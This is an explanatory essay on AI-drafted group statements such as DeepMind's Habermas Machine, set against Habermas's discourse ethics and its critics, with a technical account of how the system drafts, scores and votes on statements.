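# AI-Drafted Consensus Statements and Whether Real Agreement Makes a Norm Valid

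## AI-drafted group statements and the idea of a valid norm

An AI-drafted group statement is a short text that a language model writes from the individual opinions of a group's members, who then rate, rank or vote on it. Since 2022, researchers, most prominently at Google DeepMind, have run experiments with such statements on political questions in Britain. AI companies have also used public votes and rankings to choose principles for how their own models behave. Both practices produce measurable agreement. Whether that agreement makes a norm valid is a question for moral and political philosophy, and in particular for the theory of Jürgen Habermas, after whom DeepMind named its system the Habermas Machine.

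In a hypothetical example, five adults in Britain each spend five minutes privately writing their views on lowering the voting age to 16. Two are for it, two are against it, and one would allow it in local elections only. A model uses their five paragraphs to write a joint statement, which says that young people's involvement in politics matters, that schools do not yet prepare them well for it, and that a trial in local elections, with better civic education, would be a sensible start. Four agree with the statement and one disagrees. The question and procedure come from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), in which participants typically worked in groups of five and wrote about 65 words each.

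The four-to-one result shows that four people read a text and marked a point on the "agree" side of a scale, but not why they did so. One may hold exactly the view in the text. Another may have liked the wording or been glad to find her own worry in it. Tessler and colleagues allow that participants may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", while their own view remains somewhat different. Even knowing all four people's motives would not settle whether Britain ought to lower the voting age. So it helps to ask separately whether people assented, why they assented, and how their assent affects the statement's standing.

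*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes three participants' answers to whether road speed limits should be lowered. One was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another said yes outright, citing pollution, fuel, tyre particles and road deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. According to the model's draft, current limits are appropriate, enforcement should be stricter near places such as schools, and people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The draft keeps the second participant's concerns about fuel and pollution as topics for public education but omits the demand for lower limits. That participant might endorse the draft anyway, and someone who looked only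 at the ratings would then count one more supporter of the present limits.

A draft can also include ideas that nobody in the group wrote. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, reports that in one five-person session on compulsory voting in the 2024 study, the winning statement proposed that the government raise turnout by non-coercive means, which none of the five had suggested. By the end, four of them opposed fining people who don't vote, and one still dissented.

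### The AI terms and the main projects

Interest in such systems, which can draft a joint statement in seconds, comes from the limits of older methods. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents meet to discuss a public question, is expensive and has room for few people, and some participants have more influence than others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American rules for allocating donor kidneys, which experts, patients and advocates reworked through public consultation. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the outcome, but the process took 20 years.

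A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to summarise, continue or answer text that a user gives it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change the model's output in a particular direction. Bakker and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their model on draft statements that participants had rated highly for quality.

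A reward model is a model that developers train to predict how much a person will like a text. In the DeepMind experiments, it takes one participant's written opinion and one draft statement and returns a score, and the system uses these scores to choose among drafts. An AI model's constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train the model's behaviour, such as being honest with its users.

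The main experiments and projects, in order of date:

- November 2022: Bakker and colleagues publish the forerunner of the Habermas Machine, which they developed and tested with 3,211 participants in Britain.
- April and May 2023: DeepMind and the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation with experience of running citizens' assemblies, hold an online assembly of 200 people with the Habermas Machine as mediator.
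- 2023: The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invite members of the American public to propose and vote on principles for a model's constitution. They call the project Collective Constitutional AI.
- October 2024: Tessler and colleagues present the Habermas Machine in the journal *Science*, with experiments on 5,734 participants.
- 2025: OpenAI collects public views on its Model Spec, the document in which the company sets out how it wants its models to behave.
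- May 2026: *Habermolt* (2026) introduces a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so that the people themselves need not read, write and return as the discussion moves on.

### Discourse ethics and its two principles

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist. He was fifteen when the war in Europe ended, and what he learned of Nazi crimes from the Nuremberg trials shaped his politics for life. His first major book, published in 1962, traced how people in early modern Europe came to criticise their governments through public argument in coffee houses, salons and journals. His main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), distinguishes two ways of getting people to act together, communicative and strategic action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* illustrates the difference with a snowed-in road.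 Neighbours who talk the matter over and agree to take turns shovelling act communicatively. A rich neighbour who hints to the mayor that a campaign donation depends on a clear road acts strategically. Both methods get the road cleared, but only the first produces an agreement based on reasons.

Discourse ethics applies this idea to morality. Habermas developed it alongside his colleague Karl-Otto Apel, who tried to derive a minimal ethics directly from what anyone who argues must presuppose. Habermas thought that no moral norms follow directly from those presuppositions, so his theory contains no list of duties. It describes how people can test the norms they already dispute.

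The discourse principle, D, is the more general part of the test. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) states that a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it in practical discourse, which is argument about what people ought to do, in which participants offer reasons to convince one another. Because of the word "only", D rules out a norm that some affected person could not accept, but it does not establish that the remaining norms are valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the 1983 wording referred to norms that meet, or could meet, with everyone's approval, and later versions keep only the "could".

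Habermas also uses "accept" narrowly, to mean that people agree to a norm because reasons have convinced them that it deserves recognition. He contrasts this with a contract, which each party signs because it serves that party's own ends. Two political camps that compromise on a tax rate may have a good contract in this sense, even though neither believes the rate is right.

Under the principle of universalization (U), a norm is valid when everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept the effects that general observance of it would foreseeably have on each person's interests and values. To test a norm that doctors may lie to patients to spare them distress, the participants would first ask what happens when doctors do this as a general practice. Some patients would escape weeks of fear, but no patient could rely on a reassuring diagnosis, and some of the dying would lose the chance to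 put their affairs in order. Each participant then says how these effects bear on her own interests and values, and the others have to consider the norm from her position as well as their own. The norm fails if some of them could agree only under pressure, or only because they had not understood what the practice would mean for them.

The qualification "foreseeable" keeps the demand achievable. Participants judge typical situations using what they know, and they leave unusual cases, such as a patient who might harm himself on hearing the truth, to a separate discussion of how the norm applies. U reworks Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, and the word "jointly" marks the difference. A person can apply Kant's test alone, by asking whether she could will her own principle as a law for everyone. Habermas wants her to put the principle to the other people, since she may be mistaken about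 what they need or how they see themselves.

Habermas reserves U for moral questions, which concern what is equally in everyone's interest. He calls questions about how a particular community wants to live "ethical" and questions about the best means to a given goal "pragmatic". The voting age and the speed limit are matters of law and policy that involve all three kinds of question, so U would need adjustment to fit them, whereas D already fits because Habermas later widened it to cover every norm of action, including legal ones.

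U has weaker foundations than its prominence suggests. Habermas at first hoped to derive it logically from the rules of argument and an idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation works, and he came to present U as a hypothesis, the best available explanation of what people do when they justify moral norms. A procedure that falls short of U therefore fails to meet an influential standard, but that failure may not matter to someone who rejects the standard.

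### The four conditions of discourse

Anyone who argues in earnest, Habermas holds, already takes certain things for granted about the discussion, because trying to convince people would otherwise make no sense. He names four of these presuppositions as the most important:

1. The discussion shuts out nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
2. All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
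3. The participants mean what they say.
4. No coercion, external or internal, affects their answers, so that only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.

An earlier, more detailed list, which Habermas borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, specifies what an equal opportunity includes. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. On this reading, a person who can submit an opinion but cannot challenge anyone else's has only part of what the second condition requires.

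These are rules for arguing, and Habermas denies that they are also moral duties. The rule that everybody may speak in a discussion does not oblige anyone to treat people equally outside it. He needs this point to answer critics who suspect that his theory is circular because it builds equality into the rules of argument and then derives norms of equality from those rules.

Real discussions do not fully meet the four conditions, and the theory does not require them to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the conditions as an ideal that actual discussions approximate. People can reasonably take a result to be valid as long as they can presume that the discussion came close enough, but discovering a violation casts doubt on the result. The five people who discussed the voting age were all adults, as were all the participants in the 2024 study, so the discussion included no sixteen-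 or seventeen-year-olds, whom a lower voting age concerns most directly. Under the first condition, their absence is enough to put the group's statement in doubt as a verdict on the voting age, even if all five participants had endorsed it.

### Acceptance, legitimacy and validity

People accept a norm when they go along with it or say that they agree with it. A norm is valid when it deserves to be accepted, whether or not anyone accepts it. Decisions and those who make them are legitimate when the decision-makers have a right to have others treat their decisions as binding.

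Suppose the owners of twelve flats in a block have all signed rules that let their association decide upkeep matters by majority vote. At a properly called meeting, the association votes nine to three to make the three ground-floor households clean the shared staircase every week. The decision is legitimate because the association had the authority to make it and followed its rules. The three households probably ought to do the cleaning while they try to get the decision reversed. But the rule seems to fail Habermas's test, because it puts the whole burden on the people who use the stairs least, and it is hard to think of a reason for this that they could accept.

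Two years later, the three households may have stopped complaining out of habit or fatigue. All twelve would then accept the rule, but it would be no fairer than before. An owner with no authority might instead pin up a rota under which each floor takes its turn. The rota may well be valid, because everyone could accept it, even though nobody follows it or has to yet.

Habermas's standard for legitimate laws is stricter than the association's rulebook. In his political theory, a statute is legitimate only if it can win the assent of all citizens in a lawmaking process that proceeds by argument and itself has a legal basis. He also expects the resulting law to be compatible with morality, but he still distinguishes legitimacy from morality. A legislature can have the right to decide a question and still decide it wrongly, which is one reason he wants the public to be able to reopen any decision.

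This theory still connects agreement to validity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a consensus reached in a sufficiently good discourse as a good indication that a norm is valid, though philosophers dispute whether real agreement can ever do more than indicate validity.

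## Whether real agreement can make a norm valid

An agreement can bear on a norm in three ways. It is constitutive if it wholly or partly makes the norm valid. It is evidential if it indicates whether the norm is valid on other grounds. It is authorising if it permits people to act on the norm and hold one another to it, even when they could have chosen a better one.

Agreement can create a norm, provide evidence or give permission. Two friends who agree to meet at six make six the right time to turn up, though seven would have done just as well before they agreed. When five doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, she has good reason to believe it, but their agreement doesn't make it true. A patient who consents to an operation gives the surgeon permission to perform it, and that permission was valid even if the operation later proves to have been a poor choice.

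Moral and political norms are harder to sort. Suppose forty households in a hill village share a stream. In a dry June, they meet twice and agree unanimously on a rule for the summer: each night, four households may turn the whole stream onto their fields, so each household gets a turn every ten days. The villagers may have made the rule right, discovered that it was right, or only given one another permission to follow it. Habermas comes closer than most philosophers to saying that people can make a norm right by agreeing on it, but he sets conditions that no village meeting fully satisfies.

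### Why Habermas wants a real discussion

In *Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification* (1983), Habermas insists that people who want to justify a norm have to talk to one another. Cristina Lafont (2002), in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, quotes the two assumptions on which he thinks his theory depends. The first is that people can argue about what is right much as they argue about what is true. The second is that justifying a norm takes a real discussion, which an argument in one person's head can't replace.

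His case for real discussion rests on two observations. Each person is the final judge of her own interests, and others who judge for her tend to favour theirs. But she describes her needs in terms she shares with other people, and those terms can mislead her. A farmer might tell a village meeting that she needs water at dawn, because her family has always watered then. A neighbour with the same soil tells her that he waters at midnight and loses less water to the sun. She thinks it over and decides that she needs damp ground by mid-morning, so a night rota now suits her. Someone who had only imagined himself in her place, with her stated demand, would not have discovered that.

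This is why Habermas asks participants to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and each other, including the words they use, as well as to sympathize. He thinks Kant missed this because Kant, as a man of the eighteenth century, assumed people's lives were similar enough for anyone to imagine being in anyone else's situation. Habermas had opposed a related mistake since the 1960s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his early political writings attack the view that values are brute facts about people, which leaders can only add up or choose between and argument can never change.

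No discussion can include everyone whom a norm affects, since some of them are not yet born. Habermas therefore lets participants argue on behalf of those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if two people may speak for everyone else, their conversation hardly differs from one conscientious person's private reflection. The objection seems right that they don't differ in kind, but conversation is more reliable, because two people catch mistakes that one would miss, and forty catch more. This reliability makes real agreement better evidence that a norm is valid, but Habermas wanted agreement to be more than evidence.

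The encyclopedia also discusses Christopher McMahon, who questions the meaning of "jointly" in Habermas's principle of universalization, which requires that everyone concerned could jointly accept a norm's effects. On a weak reading, each person judges for herself which norm serves everyone's interests, and the judgements coincide. On a strong reading, which McMahon attributes to Habermas, only the group as a whole can judge. McMahon finds the strong reading incoherent. If everybody suspends judgement until the others have voted, nobody has a view to vote on. As soon as one person breaks the norm, the joint judgement behind it no longer exists, so nobody can call her act a violation.

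Habermas can answer both of McMahon's complaints because he also says that agreement depends on a yes or no from each individual that nobody else can give for her. She can form an opinion, listen to others, and change her mind. A villager who takes extra water at night has offered no reason against the rota, so taking the water does not affect the rota's validity. But this answer describes individual judgements that converge after discussion, which is close to the weak reading.

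### Habermas's change of view

In the early 1970s Habermas held a consensus theory of truth, on which a statement is true if everyone taking part in a discussion under ideal conditions would accept it. He reasoned that people cannot compare a statement directly with the world and can only support it with other statements, so he defined truth by the outcome of that discussion. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Habermas notes that his early statements of the theory are somewhat unclear, but that on one reading he explained both empirical truth and moral rightness in this way.

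The consensus theory of truth fits badly with how people use the word "true". López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, describes two mismatches that Lafont identified. First, a claim can be more or less justified, but not more or less true. Second, a claim can lose its justification when new evidence arrives, but people don't then say that it has stopped being true. In 1970, doctors had reasonable grounds for blaming most stomach ulcers on stress and acid. They lost that justification when researchers found that a bacterium causes many ulcers, but the bacterium had been causing them all along, regardless of what doctors agreed on. Habermas came to see the problem, and he never allowed his main essay on the theory to be published in English.

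By *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas had given up the consensus theory of truth but kept a consensus theory of moral validity. He argues there that the objective world makes a factual statement true, and that agreement at best indicates its truth. Agreement on moral norms under ideal conditions does more than authorise a moral judgement, because it guarantees that the judgement is correct. He takes moral validity to consist in being rightly assertible under ideal conditions. He had already drawn the contrast in his essay on communicative ethics, where rational acceptability "makes a constructive contribution to the validity of moral norms".

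Habermas treats the two cases differently because rivers and bacteria exist whether or not anyone describes them, while the social world consists of relationships that people maintain through their own beliefs, practices and language. In his view, a claim that a norm is valid has nothing to match beyond the norm's deserving recognition. People cannot choose the rules of impartial argument at will, but within those rules they partly discover and partly construct the norms they live by.

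Real discussions fall short of the ideal conditions of discourse, and no observer could certify that one had met them. So even on Habermas's most ambitious view, a show of hands in the village hall does not by itself make the water rule valid. The rule's validity depends on what everyone concerned would agree to under far better conditions, and the villagers' actual agreement is a fallible way of finding that out. However, Habermas sometimes writes as though an agreement reached through discussion already contributed to a norm's validity.

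### Wellmer on what consensus adds to the reasons

Albrecht Wellmer, a German philosopher and former assistant to Habermas in Frankfurt, attacked the link between consensus and validity in *Ethics and Dialogue* (1986). He argues that people call a consensus rational because they think good reasons produced it. But anyone who has those reasons already has grounds for accepting the conclusion. Everyone's agreement cannot be one more ground of the same kind, and it does not improve bad reasons.

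A villager defending the rota might argue that the soil keeps more of the water at night, that the channel can serve no more than four fields at once, and that the turns come round equally. If she added "and all forty of us agree", she would be reporting that these reasons had persuaded everyone, and a sceptic who doubted the point about the soil could fairly reply that all forty might be wrong about it.

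Habermas's best reply is that nobody can list the good reasons independently of arguing. People can dispute what counts as a good reason, but they can settle that dispute only by more argument. He concludes that the features of the procedure must ultimately explain why its results deserve to be presumed valid. This persuasively explains how people find out which reasons are good, but it does not show that surviving discussion makes a reason good, any more than passing inspection makes a bridge strong. López de Lizaga puts the general objection to the consensus theory of truth similarly: consensus may be a criterion for telling what is true, but it does not define truth, and people can use the criterion only if they can point to something other than their own acceptance.

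Wellmer's argument does less damage to the idea that agreement is evidence for a norm. A newcomer who missed both meetings and knows nothing about the soil has a reason to think the rule is sensible, because the vote was unanimous. Even a villager who followed every argument learns something when thirty-nine others, with different fields and grudges, fail to find an objection. López de Lizaga points out that Kant reasoned this way about truth. If people who differ from one another all reach the same judgement, their agreement most likely comes from the object they are judging.

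Kant's reasoning depends on people judging separately, and an example with invented figures shows how much. Suppose a villager who thinks a rule through approves a good one nine times in ten, and approves a bad one half the time because she misses its fault. One approval then multiplies the odds that the rule is good by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five independent approvals multiply the odds by 1.8⁵, or about 19. If four of the five villagers simply followed the first speaker, the minutes would still record five approvals, but together they would multiply the odds by only 1.8.

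Another argument supports Habermas against Wellmer. Some norms distribute burdens, and whether people mind carrying a burden is relevant to whether its distribution is fair. If the households with the steepest fields sincerely say that they don't mind a later turn, they change the case for the rule as well as report on it. Their consent therefore helps make the norm right. But each household's willingness contributes separately, and the collective fact that all forty agree adds nothing further.

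### Lafont and the interests behind the agreement

If consensus matters because of the reasons behind it, those reasons must bear on something. For Lafont, they bear on whether a norm is equally in everyone's interest, which is also how she defines a morally right norm. She means interests that human beings cannot give up if they are to go on living as rational beings. A norm either protects these interests equally or it does not, and people who argue about the norm are trying to find out which. She describes this as a modest realism, since it commits her only to the interests that people have.

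To explain what this does to Habermas's procedure, Lafont borrows a distinction from the American philosopher John Rawls, which López de Lizaga illustrates with Rawls's own examples:

- A perfect procedure reliably produces a result that people can recognise as fair independently, as when the person who cuts a cake has to take the last slice.
- An imperfect procedure aims at a result that people can define independently but may miss it, as when a court convicts an innocent defendant.
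- A pure procedure has no independent standard. Whoever wins a fair lottery ought to have the prize, and there is nothing else for the result to be right about.

Habermas seems to treat moral discussion as a pure procedure under ideal conditions, whereas Lafont thinks it works like a trial. Everyone, including Habermas, accepts that a moral discussion can go wrong. He says that a norm's claim to validity is indexed to the time and the knowledge available. Lafont replies that rightness is not indexed in this way. People do not say that slavery was just until the arguments against it improved. But people's justification for believing a norm right can change with time, so that justification must be what the procedure delivers.

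Habermas could respond by making the ideal conditions so demanding that they exclude error. Lafont thinks this leaves the theory without content. Participants would have to know every effect of a norm and every interest it touches, and no rule of discussion can give them that knowledge. If they had it, they would already know the answer and would not need to convince one another. But if human beings can meet the conditions, their agreement may be mistaken, so rightness cannot consist in it. Lafont also cites the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, who argued that if the actual agreement decides the matter, it is an act of collective will, and the question becomes who shares in the power to decide. Habermas has always rejected that description of his theory, but Lafont argues that he can do so only if there is something for the participants to get right.

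López de Lizaga defends Habermas by arguing that when an agreement turns out to be bad, people find a flaw in the discussion behind it. Sometimes the discussion was unequal. He gives the example of the Spanish opponents of the Enlightenment who cheered King Ferdinand VII with "Long live our chains!" A critic can challenge their consent without appealing to universal interests, by pointing out that they had nothing like the education or freedom of expression they needed to form their opinion freely. In other cases the discussion left somebody out. López de Lizaga concludes that moral discussions are pure procedures that people always carry out with imperfect knowledge. He also thinks that realism misdescribes the participants, who come to reconcile conflicting interests and do not see themselves as researchers making a discovery. In his view, Lafont still has to explain how anybody knows the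 universal interests before discussing them.

His reply works better for exclusion than for unforeseen effects. He grants that fairer rules of discussion would not have revealed effects such as the long-run ecological damage from industrial growth, and he answers that realists cannot foresee such damage either. That is true, but Lafont's claim is about what made the norm wrong, not about how to forecast its effects. In the ecological case, the damage seems to explain the wrongness better than any flaw in the discussion does. Exclusion raises the same doubt. If the people left out would gladly have said yes, their absence leaves the norm unproven without making it wrong. If they would have said no, their reason matters, and it will usually be some harm that existed before anyone asked them.

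López de Lizaga himself finds one of Lafont's arguments especially convincing. She argues that without common interests for people to discover, nobody can tell a rational consensus from a compromise in which each side takes what it can get. He looks for a procedural way to distinguish them. Habermas's contrast between agreeing for reasons and signing a contract suggests asking whether each party accepted the norm on grounds it thought the others should accept too. This test separates the two cases, but the shared grounds will again be about something, most naturally how the norm treats everybody's interests.

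On balance, Lafont's account of what makes a norm right is more convincing. It still allows agreement to help make a norm right, within limits, because interests that everyone shares seldom single out one norm. If a rota that begins at the top of the village and one that begins at the bottom protect everybody equally well, the village's choice settles which one its members ought to follow.

### Benhabib's continuing conversation

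Critics have also questioned the procedure itself. *Habermasian Constructivism* (2020) describes a dilemma for any theory on which a procedure makes norms right. If the procedure's rules are moral, the theory assumes some of the morality it was supposed to explain. If they are non-moral, it is hard to see why the results should bind anyone morally. Such dilemmas are named after Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts that the rules are moral and traces them to what it is to reason and act at all. David Enoch has objected that a person can ask why she should care about being an agent in that sense instead of a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks an agent's commitments. Habermas treats the rules of argument as morally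 neutral, so he has to explain how duties follow from them.

Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher sympathetic to discourse ethics, openly accepts the moral assumptions. She argues that Habermas's principle of universalization is redundant, and that his more general discourse principle needs support from two moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Respect requires recognising everyone capable of speech and action as a participant, and reciprocity gives each of them the same right to raise topics and ask for reasons. *La disputa en torno a la comunidad* (1999) counts her, along with Wellmer and Thomas McCarthy, among the internal critics who wanted to keep Habermas's normative aims without his near-transcendental foundations.

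In *Situating the Self* (1992), Benhabib shifts the emphasis away from consensus, arguing that consent alone is not a criterion of moral validity and that philosophers should focus on how people reach it. She would judge a moral conversation less by whether it ends in agreement than by whether the participants maintain the practices and relationships that let them keep reasoning together. On this view, the villagers' unanimity in June matters less than their willingness to take a complaint seriously in August.

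Her proposal has an obvious drawback, since crops need water by a certain date. Some arrangement stays in force while a conversation continues, and people who benefit from it can keep talking for longer than people who don't. Habermas can also reply that he never treated any agreement as final. Both replies have force, but most of her argument still holds. She is right that a consensus counts for little without a decent process behind it, and right to want the matter kept open. But she gives no reason for anyone to comply with a decision in the meantime. People need such a reason, and the authorising role of agreement can provide it without anyone having to believe that the discussion has reached the truth.

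Benhabib also objects that a theory confined to questions of justice for people in general loses sight of the "concrete other", a particular person with a history and others to care for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this probably does not refute Habermas, since he asks people to exchange perspectives with actual others. If anything, her objection strengthens the case for hearing from people directly rather than through a representative.

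### Dworkin on hypothetical contracts

Habermas's principles concern norms that people *could* accept. In *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on Rawls, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin warned against treating what people could or would accept as if they had accepted it. Rawls had defended principles of justice as those that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one.

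He gives the example of two people playing poker who discover in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other, who expects to win, refuses. The first may say that her opponent would have agreed to this if they had discussed the possibility before the game. But he cannot be bound by an agreement he never made. She is really pointing out that abandoning the hand is fair, and that only somebody with money at stake would deny it. She could have said this without mentioning an imaginary agreement.

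Dworkin's point does not refute Habermas's claim that a norm's validity depends on what people could accept, because Habermas never meant acceptance as a contract. He means that the reasons for the norm are good enough to convince each person, which is roughly what Dworkin thinks the poker player meant. But Dworkin's point does show that people have not consented to a norm just because they could accept it. If a person could accept a norm but never has, others can give her reasons to follow it but cannot tell her that she promised to.

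Wellmer denies that people's actual agreement improves the reasons for a norm, and Dworkin denies that an agreement they never made can commit them to it. If both are right, as they seem to be, a norm's validity rests mainly on reasons that hold whether or not anyone has voted. Permission and commitment come from things people have done, such as consenting, voting under rules that already bound them, or appointing someone to decide.

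### The water rule after the complaint

Below the village is a hamlet of nine households that fill their cisterns from the stream at night. Since June the stream has run as usual by day but stopped after dark, and by August the cisterns are low and the vegetable plots have failed. Nobody in the village knew about the cisterns or had asked the hamlet. The village's vote is still unanimous when two of the hamlet's residents come to complain.

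The visit refutes the claim that the villagers made their rule valid by agreeing on it. By Habermas's own standard, their agreement could not do this because it did not include everyone concerned. López de Lizaga would say that the rule fails because the discussion excluded nine households and missed a relevant effect. Lafont would say that it fails because it emptied the nine households' cisterns, and that the village overlooked this because those households were absent from the discussion. Both can say that the rule was already unjust in June, when everyone consulted thought it fair. Within the village, the agreement keeps its small constitutive role. If a revised rota leaves the hamlet enough water, the forty households should still follow the order of turns they chose.

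The vote is no evidence about whether the rule harms the hamlet. In the earlier arithmetic, an approval counted as evidence because villagers were more likely to approve a good rule than a bad one. But a villager who knows nothing of the cisterns is just as likely to approve a rule that harms the hamlet as one that doesn't, so each vote multiplies the odds by one, and even forty votes leave them unchanged. The agreement is still good evidence that equal turns suit the forty households and that four fields at a time is workable. Even this needs to be checked again, because some villagers may have approved the rule on the understanding that it hurt nobody.

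What the agreement authorises depends on who agreed to it. Much of its force remains among the villagers themselves. Someone who opened her sluice out of turn in July wronged the neighbours who were keeping to the rota, and the hamlet's complaint does not excuse her. But the forty households could not give permission on behalf of the nine, so they never had authority to take the hamlet's water. Ignorance might lessen their blame for what they did before August, but they can no longer plead it, and they would be knowingly doing wrong if they continued to drain the stream every night.

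The village also cannot answer that the hamlet would have agreed if somebody had asked. Perhaps it would have, in return for two nights' flow a week. That would be a good reason to propose such an arrangement now, but as Dworkin's card players show, it does not mean the hamlet consented in June. The village can fairly carry over a working organisation from its agreement. Forty households that already trust one another to keep a rota can change it quickly, and can send a negotiator whose word the others will honour.

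### What an agreement must show in each role

Someone who claims that an agreement made a norm valid has the most to prove. She must show that the discussion fully met the conditions of discourse, and that the participants understood the norm's effects and were ready to revise their views of what they needed. Minutes cannot establish all of this, especially that the participants were not deceiving themselves, so the claim remains provisional however well the meeting went. A narrower claim is easier to support. If she can show that several options were each acceptable to everyone, including people who were not at the meeting, a fair choice among them is enough to make one the norm to follow.

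Agreement is evidence for a norm only if the process would probably have failed to produce agreement on a bad one. That depends on whether the participants included people who could notice the fault, whether they heard the best case against the norm, and whether they could refuse without being penalized. It also depends on how independently they judged, since approvals that follow a respected first speaker add little evidence. This support comes in degrees and can cover only part of a norm, as the village's vote covered the rota but not the stream below the village.

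Authorisation requires a record of who agreed, what they agreed to, and what they knew, along with some assurance that they could realistically have refused. A group that means to bind dissenters or absentees must also show where it got the authority to decide for them, because the consent of those present cannot give it that authority. People must be able to reopen the matter when they learn something that would have changed their answer. But they can authorise a norm without thinking it correct. A villager who considers the rota second best, and votes for it so that everyone can go home and plant, has authorised it as fully as her most enthusiastic neighbour, though her vote is poor evidence that it is the right rule.

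## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

People who use the Habermas Machine each give their views privately to the system, which then proposes a text that all of them might endorse. They never talk to one another, whereas the villagers settled their water rule at two meetings where anyone could answer anyone else. Tessler and colleagues designed the 2024 system to work like caucus mediation, in which a human mediator sees each side alone before suggesting terms.

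The system combines two language models with a rule for counting votes. The first model drafts group statements. The second, a reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the voting rule uses those predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members don't read anything or vote themselves until after this step.

### One question from start to finish

In the 2024 experiments, groups of up to five people spent about fifteen minutes on each question and discussed three questions in an hour. They had no say in what the questions were. The researchers wrote 175 examples, used them to make a language model generate 10,000 questions, and kept about 5,500 that seemed safe, clear and likely to start a varied discussion. Each question then took the group through five steps:

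1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private.
2. The system returns a small set of group statements. Each member rates how strongly she endorses each statement and how well it argues its case, and then ranks them by how far she agrees with them.
3. The voting rule combines the members' rankings. Everyone sees the winning statement again and writes a private critique of it.
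4. The system writes new statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The members rate and rank these as well.
5. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised winner, and answers a short survey about whether her view has changed.

In the voting-age group, for instance, one member might complain in step 3 that the statement proposes a trial in local elections without an end date. The revised statements might then include one. The participants knew throughout that an algorithm was writing the statements.

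### Sixteen drafts and five predicted ballots

The drafting model is a version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly rated statements, as Bakker and colleagues had done with their own model. The model reads the question and all the opinions, then writes sixteen drafts, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The designers chose the number sixteen, and in their 2026 account of the system Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example.

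The reward model, which scores each draft for one member at a time, is a much smaller Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters. To train it, the researchers broke earlier participants' rankings into pairs. A person who ranked three statements A, B, C supplied three facts: she preferred A to B, A to C, and B to C. They then fitted a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

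P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only differences, so adding ten points to all of one person's scores would change nothing. The scores therefore rank the drafts for each person, but no score marks the point above which that person agrees with a draft.

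For a group of five, the system sorts each member's sixteen scores into a predicted ranking, counts the five rankings as ballots, and keeps the winner. It does this four times, reducing 64 texts to the four that members see on their screens. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes this as voting on two levels, with simulated elections first and then a real one in which the members choose among the four winners.

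Every predicted ballot has equal weight, which Tessler and colleagues count as a form of fairness. Equal weight helps a member less if the model predicts her ballot badly. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that this may happen to people who write in non-standard English or who find it hard to put their views into words. They suggested letting members see and correct the predictions, or asking a member a clarifying question when the model is unsure about her. The real vote can only partly make up for a bad prediction, because the draft she would have liked best may be among the sixty she never saw.

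### Counting the rankings

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997 and which the software project Debian and the foundation behind Wikipedia have used for their own votes. It starts by comparing the options two at a time. Suppose the five people discussing the voting age have three statements before them. Statement A would lower the age to 16 for all elections, B would try this in local elections only, and C would keep the age at 18. They vote as follows:

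| Number of members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

B beats A by three to two, because the member who put B first and the two who put C first all prefer B to A. B also beats C by three to two, because only the two who put C first prefer C to B. An option that beats every rival head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, and Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that his method always elects one if it exists. So B wins, although counting only first choices would have put it last, with one vote against two each for A and C.

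The rankings only determine which statement goes forward, so B can win even if no one agrees with it. The two members who put A first might think a local trial insults sixteen-year-olds. The two who put C first might see the trial as a step towards something they oppose, and the fifth might consider B the least bad of three poor statements. All five would still cast the ballots in the table. Evidence of agreement has to come from the members' separate endorsement ratings.

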